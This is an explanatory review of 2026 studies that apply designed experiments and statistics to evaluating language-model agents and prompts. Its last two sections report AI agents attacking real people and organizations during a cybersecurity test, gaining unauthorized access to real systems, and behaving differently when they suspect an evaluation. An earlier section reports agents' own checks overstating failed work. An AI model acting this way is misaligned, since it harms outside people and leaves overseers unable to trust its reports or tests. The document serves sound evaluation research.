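Language-model agents often take many steps on a task, using tools such as a web browser or code interpreter. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a small random difference near the start can lead two runs of the same agent to very different results. A single benchmark run is therefore weak evidence of how an agent usually performs, and it doesn't show how the result depends on the prompt, the tools or the settings. In 2026, several research groups varied conditions like these as factors in designed experiments.

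### Coding agents as random processes

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, treat a coding agent as a random process that turns data and a goal into a fitted model. Their data come from 28 sessions of an online game in which people form words from a few letters and can ask their neighbours for more. In each run, an agent explored the data without human help and submitted a program, which the researchers scored on sessions the agent had not seen. They varied six factors.

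| Factor | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Codex (with GPT-5.5), Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Task | Predict a player's next action, simulate whole games |
| Target measure | Two for each task |
| Reasoning effort | Low, default, maximum |
| Training data | About two-thirds of the sessions, about one-third |
| Sessions held out for scoring | Three alternative sets |

The full factorial has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations, and He and colleagues ran each one once. They recorded eight responses per run. Two were quality scores, on the target measure and on the task's other measure, and two were the dollar cost and the time taken. The other four described the complexity of the process: the numbers of candidate models, features and logged decisions, and the length of the submitted program.

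The effort settings mean different things for the two agents, and each quality measure has its own scale. The researchers therefore split the runs into eight groups, one for each combination of agent, task and target, with 18 runs in each. For every response in a group, they fitted

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + adjustments for training data and held-out sessions

where x₁ is −1, 0 or 1 for low, default and maximum effort and captures a steady trend. The second term, with x₂ equal to 1, −2 and 1, captures curvature.

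Higher effort settings clearly increased resource use. From the lowest to the highest setting, the median amount of newly processed text rose from 29,400 to 91,600 tokens (short chunks of text) for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. The median number of candidate models rose from three to six. The effects on quality were less consistent. The next table gives p-values from a pooled analysis of the two agents. The Bonferroni cutoff for four targets is 0.0125.

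| Target measure | Effort | Agent | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting all actions | 0.075 | 0.997 | 0.054 |
| Predicting rare actions | 0.108 | < 0.001 | 0.314 |
| Simulating players' totals | 0.926 | 0.288 | < 0.001 |
| Simulating changes from word to word | 0.029 | 0.107 | 0.686 |

The choice of target also mattered, because agents did better on whichever measure the prompt told them to optimize. He and colleagues conclude that effort controls resource use more than quality, but they may underestimate its effect on quality for the last target. The effort column reports a joint test of trend and curvature, but the trend alone has a p-value of 0.009. Raising effort from the lowest level to the highest reduced the error by about 0.10. For comparison, the best type of simulator had a median error of 0.16 on the same measure.

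They also combined quality and cost into a utility, which is the average of the two quality scores minus the average of the logarithms of the two costs, all in standard deviations. They leave other weightings to future work. More effort lowered this utility in all eight groups, significantly in seven. But effort largely determines cost, while quality also varies for other reasons, so a useful gain in quality can amount to fewer standard deviations than the rise in cost. The utility also doesn't account for how much money is at stake. A developer who expects a better model to be worth thousands of dollars would gladly spend a few more dollars on a run.

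Codex appeared much cheaper, with a median cost of $0.60 compared with $4.19 for Claude Code. However, the Codex figure is an estimate based on token counts, at $6.50 per million tokens. At that price, $0.60 buys about 92,000 tokens, which is in the range of Codex's newly processed text alone. The estimate therefore seems to leave out cached text that the agent reread, and such text accounts for most of Claude Code's cost.

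The experiment also has a confound. In the prediction task, the eighteen Codex runs with the larger training set, and only those Codex runs, used an earlier wording of the prompt, so the effect of more data can't be separated from the effect of the wording. And because no combination was run twice, the analysis can't separate an agent's run-to-run variation from interactions that the statistical model omits.

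These results exclude four runs whose simulators broke the rules of the game too often. All four were among the 36 runs that targeted changes from word to word, a failure rate of 11% (95% interval 3% to 26%). For assurance, this rate may matter more than the average quality of the runs that worked. In the worst failure, a maximum-effort Claude Code run that cost $15.37, only one of 900 simulated games was valid, although the agent's own check had reported a strong score. The agents' own scores were reliable for prediction, where only one run in 72 was overconfident, but 83% of Claude Code's runs were overconfident when simulating players' totals.

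### Finding the component that matters

Many AI products combine several parts, such as a search tool, a language model and a prompt. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) presents software that treats each replaceable part as a factor, runs every combination and estimates how much each part affects the quality of the answers.

The test used a system that answers questions by combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The system had three options for finding evidence: no search, a search that returned two paragraphs, and a search that returned 12, from which a language model picked the best two (reranking). It also had three options for the model that wrote the answer. The third factor was a dummy component that did nothing whether on or off. Each of the 18 combinations answered the same 50 questions once, and an AI judge scored the 900 answers as 0, 1 or 2. The averages, with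 the dummy's two settings combined, were as follows.

| | No search | Search | Search and reranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 1.30 | 1.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.13 | 1.61 | 1.78 |

Search had by far the largest effect, the choice of model had a smaller one, and the dummy factor had no significant effect (p = 0.68). Search and model also interacted (p = 0.002). Without search, the largest model scored 0.77 points higher than the smallest, but with search and reranking it led by only 0.19. With search, a small model can read the answer from a retrieved paragraph instead of relying on what it learned in training.

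Part of this narrowing could come from the scoring scale, because scores near 2 have little room to rise. On a log-odds scale, the largest model's advantage over the smallest was still significantly bigger without search than with it (p < 0.001). But adding reranking made no significant difference to that advantage (p = 0.79), so the further narrowing from 0.31 to 0.19 is weak evidence of an interaction.

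CAFE's analysis uses a mixed-effects model, which combines the fixed effects of the factors with random effects for the particular questions in the test. In its simplest form,

score = average for the combination + u + ε

where u is how much easier or harder a question is than average, and ε is the remaining error. The model assumes that the values of u come from a normal distribution and estimates its variance. For scores of 0, 1 and 2, CAFE applies the same idea to the log-odds of reaching each score.

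In this experiment, however, the software could not estimate u in the main analysis, so it used a method that treats all the answers as independent. The dummy component suggests that the answers were not independent. Two combinations that differ only in the dummy are the same system answering the same 50 questions twice. With independent answers, their averages would typically differ by about 0.15. Across the nine pairs, the typical difference was only 0.04, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 between repeated answers to the same question.

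Lukassen and colleagues checked for false alarms by randomly shuffling the 900 scores 500 times, and the software flagged an effect in 4.9% of tests, close to the intended 5%. But shuffling also breaks the link between each question and its scores, so this check covers only independent answers. The ranking of the 18 combinations was similar on random halves of the questions (average correlation 0.91), which is a better sign. The AI judge also agreed closely with two human experts who scored 61 of the answers.

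### Why repeated runs are not independent

An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, because some tasks are harder than others. Repeating a run shows how consistent the agent is on that task, but gives little information about tasks outside the test. If an agent runs *r* times on each of *q* tasks and has an overall success rate *p*, the standard error of that rate is

√(p(1 − p) × (1 + (r − 1)ρ)/(qr))

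where ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same task. Suppose there are 50 tasks, the success rate is 60% and ρ is 0.5.

| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error if runs were independent | Correct standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 100 | 4.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 500 | 2.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.7 points | 4.9 points |

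Ten runs on each of 50 tasks give 500 results, but these are only as informative as about 91 runs, each on a different task. Even unlimited repetition would leave a standard error of 4.9 points, because there would still be only 50 tasks. A tester who wants a precise success rate should usually add tasks before adding repetitions.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, treating the runs as independent can instead make a comparison look less precise than it is. If both agents find the same tasks hard, that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their success rates. With ten runs per task, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 if the runs are treated as independent. But one agent may be better at some tasks and worse at others. If the true difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error rises to 3.6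 points. In a model whose only random term is u, a hard task is equally hard for every agent, so the analyst has to add a second random term that lets the difference vary by task.

### Screening 15 prompt components

Developers often add instructions to a prompt, hoping to improve results. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened 15 such instructions, including "Think through this step by step", a worked example and a request to check the answer. Long lists of instructions can confuse a model, so each prompt contained exactly three of the 15, which allows 455 possible prompts. Each of their designs tested only 21 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 200 school mathematics problems for every prompt. One design therefore needed 4,200 answers, while testing all 455 prompts would need 91,000.

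A fraction this small can work because every prompt provides information about three components. In a balanced design, each component appears in four or five of the 21 prompts, and pairs of components appear together about equally often. If effects add up and one prompt's score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the effect of each component relative to the average component has a standard error of about 0.51σ. With 21 prompts of one component each, the standard error would be about 0.82σ.

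The saving depends on ignoring interactions. Each prompt contains three components, which form three pairs, so the 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs and leave at least 42 untested. Using exactly three components in every prompt also hides any effect that all the instructions share. If every instruction lowered accuracy by 1 point, all 21 scores would fall by 3 points and the differences between them would stay the same. The experiment can therefore rank the instructions, but finding out whether the best ones help requires a separate test without any of them.

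Xie and colleagues compared nine designs of 21 prompts, three of which they tuned using the results of a small pilot. Results from all three tuned designs showed that the instructions to set up equations and to organize the information in a table did harm. Results from two of the three also suggested that step-by-step reasoning and splitting the problem into parts helped.

They then built two prompts from each design, one with the three components that looked best and one with the three that looked worst, and tested them on new problems. Without any of the components, the model got about 83% right. For eight designs, the worst prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points, so the screening had found real harm. The exception was the design whose fitted model had matched its own 21 scores most closely, so a good fit to a few runs can be misleading.

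The prompts intended to help produced only small gains. The largest was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Another tuned design gained 1.1 points, the same as a design chosen at random. Xie and colleagues see a narrow advantage for their tuned designs, but the gains are too close to their standard errors to establish one. The model was already accurate, so it had little room to improve. Detecting small gains would require more problems per prompt or more prompts.

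### Stopping when an effect is too small to matter

A prompt experiment can also end early if none of the changes makes a useful difference. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (Yu, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) combines a factorial design with a stopping rule based on e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid no matter when the tester stops.

In one experiment, a DeepSeek model had to write one proof in mathematical statistics from prompts that varied in four features, with two levels each. The two features of interest were whether the description of the model's role came before or after the problem, and whether the prompt included formulas. The other two, prompt length and the precision of the role description, were included to keep their effects from distorting the results. All 16 prompts ran once in each of eight batches, producing 128 answers. The response variable was a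 proof score out of 6, minus one point for every 1,000 tokens used.

The researchers tested the hypothesis that the two features had a combined effect of at least 0.5, so evidence against it would suggest that the effect was too small to matter. After each batch, they divided the probability density of the observed effect size if the true effect were zero by its density if the true effect were 0.5. They multiplied these ratios and planned to stop once the product reached 20, which limits the risk of wrongly dismissing an effect of at least 0.5 to 5%. The product reached about 23 after the fourth batch, so the experiment needed 64 answers instead of 128. Every batch contained all 16 prompts, so the experiment tested every condition even though it stopped early.

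Yu and colleagues describe the threshold of 0.5 as roughly half a point on the scoring scale, but it corresponds to a full point. They code the levels as −1 and +1, so switching a feature changes the score by twice its coefficient. In the complete data, including formulas had a coefficient of 0.283, which is a gain of 0.57 points. A manager who cares about half a point might want to keep the formulas, even though their coefficient is below the threshold.

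All 128 answers were attempts at the same proof. In the terms of the previous calculation, the experiment has only one task, so it can't show how the effect of formulas varies between tasks. The error guarantee also assumes normally distributed errors, although the proof score can take only seven values.

The design was not adaptive, and Yu and colleagues argue that it shouldn't be. To show that every effect is small, a tester needs good information about all of them. In their simulations, repeating the same balanced batch ended the experiment after 1.4 batches on average, compared with 5.4 for a design that shifted its runs towards the effect that looked largest.

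### Replaying a safety incident

For an agent, the most important response may be whether it harms someone while carrying out a task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of them to its model Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 of the runs. Mythos 5 therefore took such action in 21% of its runs (95% interval 11% to 35%), and the other models together did so in one of 79. The interval covers only random variation between runs of this one challenge, so it does not apply to other tasks.

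AISI then investigated the cause by replaying the incident in simulation, where the agent could not reach anyone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes recreating the original test, examining the model's reasoning and asking the model directly about the scope of its task. One factor was whether the model was told in its instructions that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Telling it this did not lower the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026).

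The model may have attacked whether or not it thought the target was real, or it may not have believed the instructions. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that the people were part of the simulation, but for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. When asked directly, it often answered that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situations. This makes simple disbelief a less convincing explanation, though a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what influences its actions during a task. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

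### A factor that testers cannot set

A language model may behave differently when its surroundings look artificial, and testers can choose what they tell it but not whether it suspects a test. Radar trials don't have this problem, so they can be designed to reproduce the conditions that affect a radar's performance. Such suspicion is common in language models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

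Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *a* its rate of harmful actions in those runs and *b* its rate in the others. The test measures

s × a + (1 − s) × b

but if models rarely suspect a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be close to *b*. Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 independent test runs. The upper 95% limit on its overall rate is then 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 runs provide direct evidence about *b*, and the upper limit for those is 7.2%.

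Even that figure may be too low or too high for ordinary use, because testers did not pick the 40 runs at random. Those runs may involve shorter or simpler tasks, in which the model had less opportunity to do harm. Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of suspicion, because a model may mention the possibility of a test without acting on it, or respond to signs of a test without mentioning the possibility.

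A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be confounded with its version. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More replays of the same scenario would estimate the improvement more precisely but would not show what caused it.

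A tester can estimate how suspicion affects behaviour by randomly varying something that influences suspicion, such as the realism of the scenario's files and messages. Suppose greater realism lowers the share of suspicious runs from 96% to 76% and raises the rate of harmful actions from 1% to 3%. Dividing the 2-point rise by the 20-point fall suggests that, in the runs where realism removed the suspicion, the harmful rate rose by 10 percentage points. This assumes that realism affects behaviour only through suspicion, but more realistic files might also make the task harder or create new opportunities for harm.

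Good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in use, but bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the model can be wrong about being in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.
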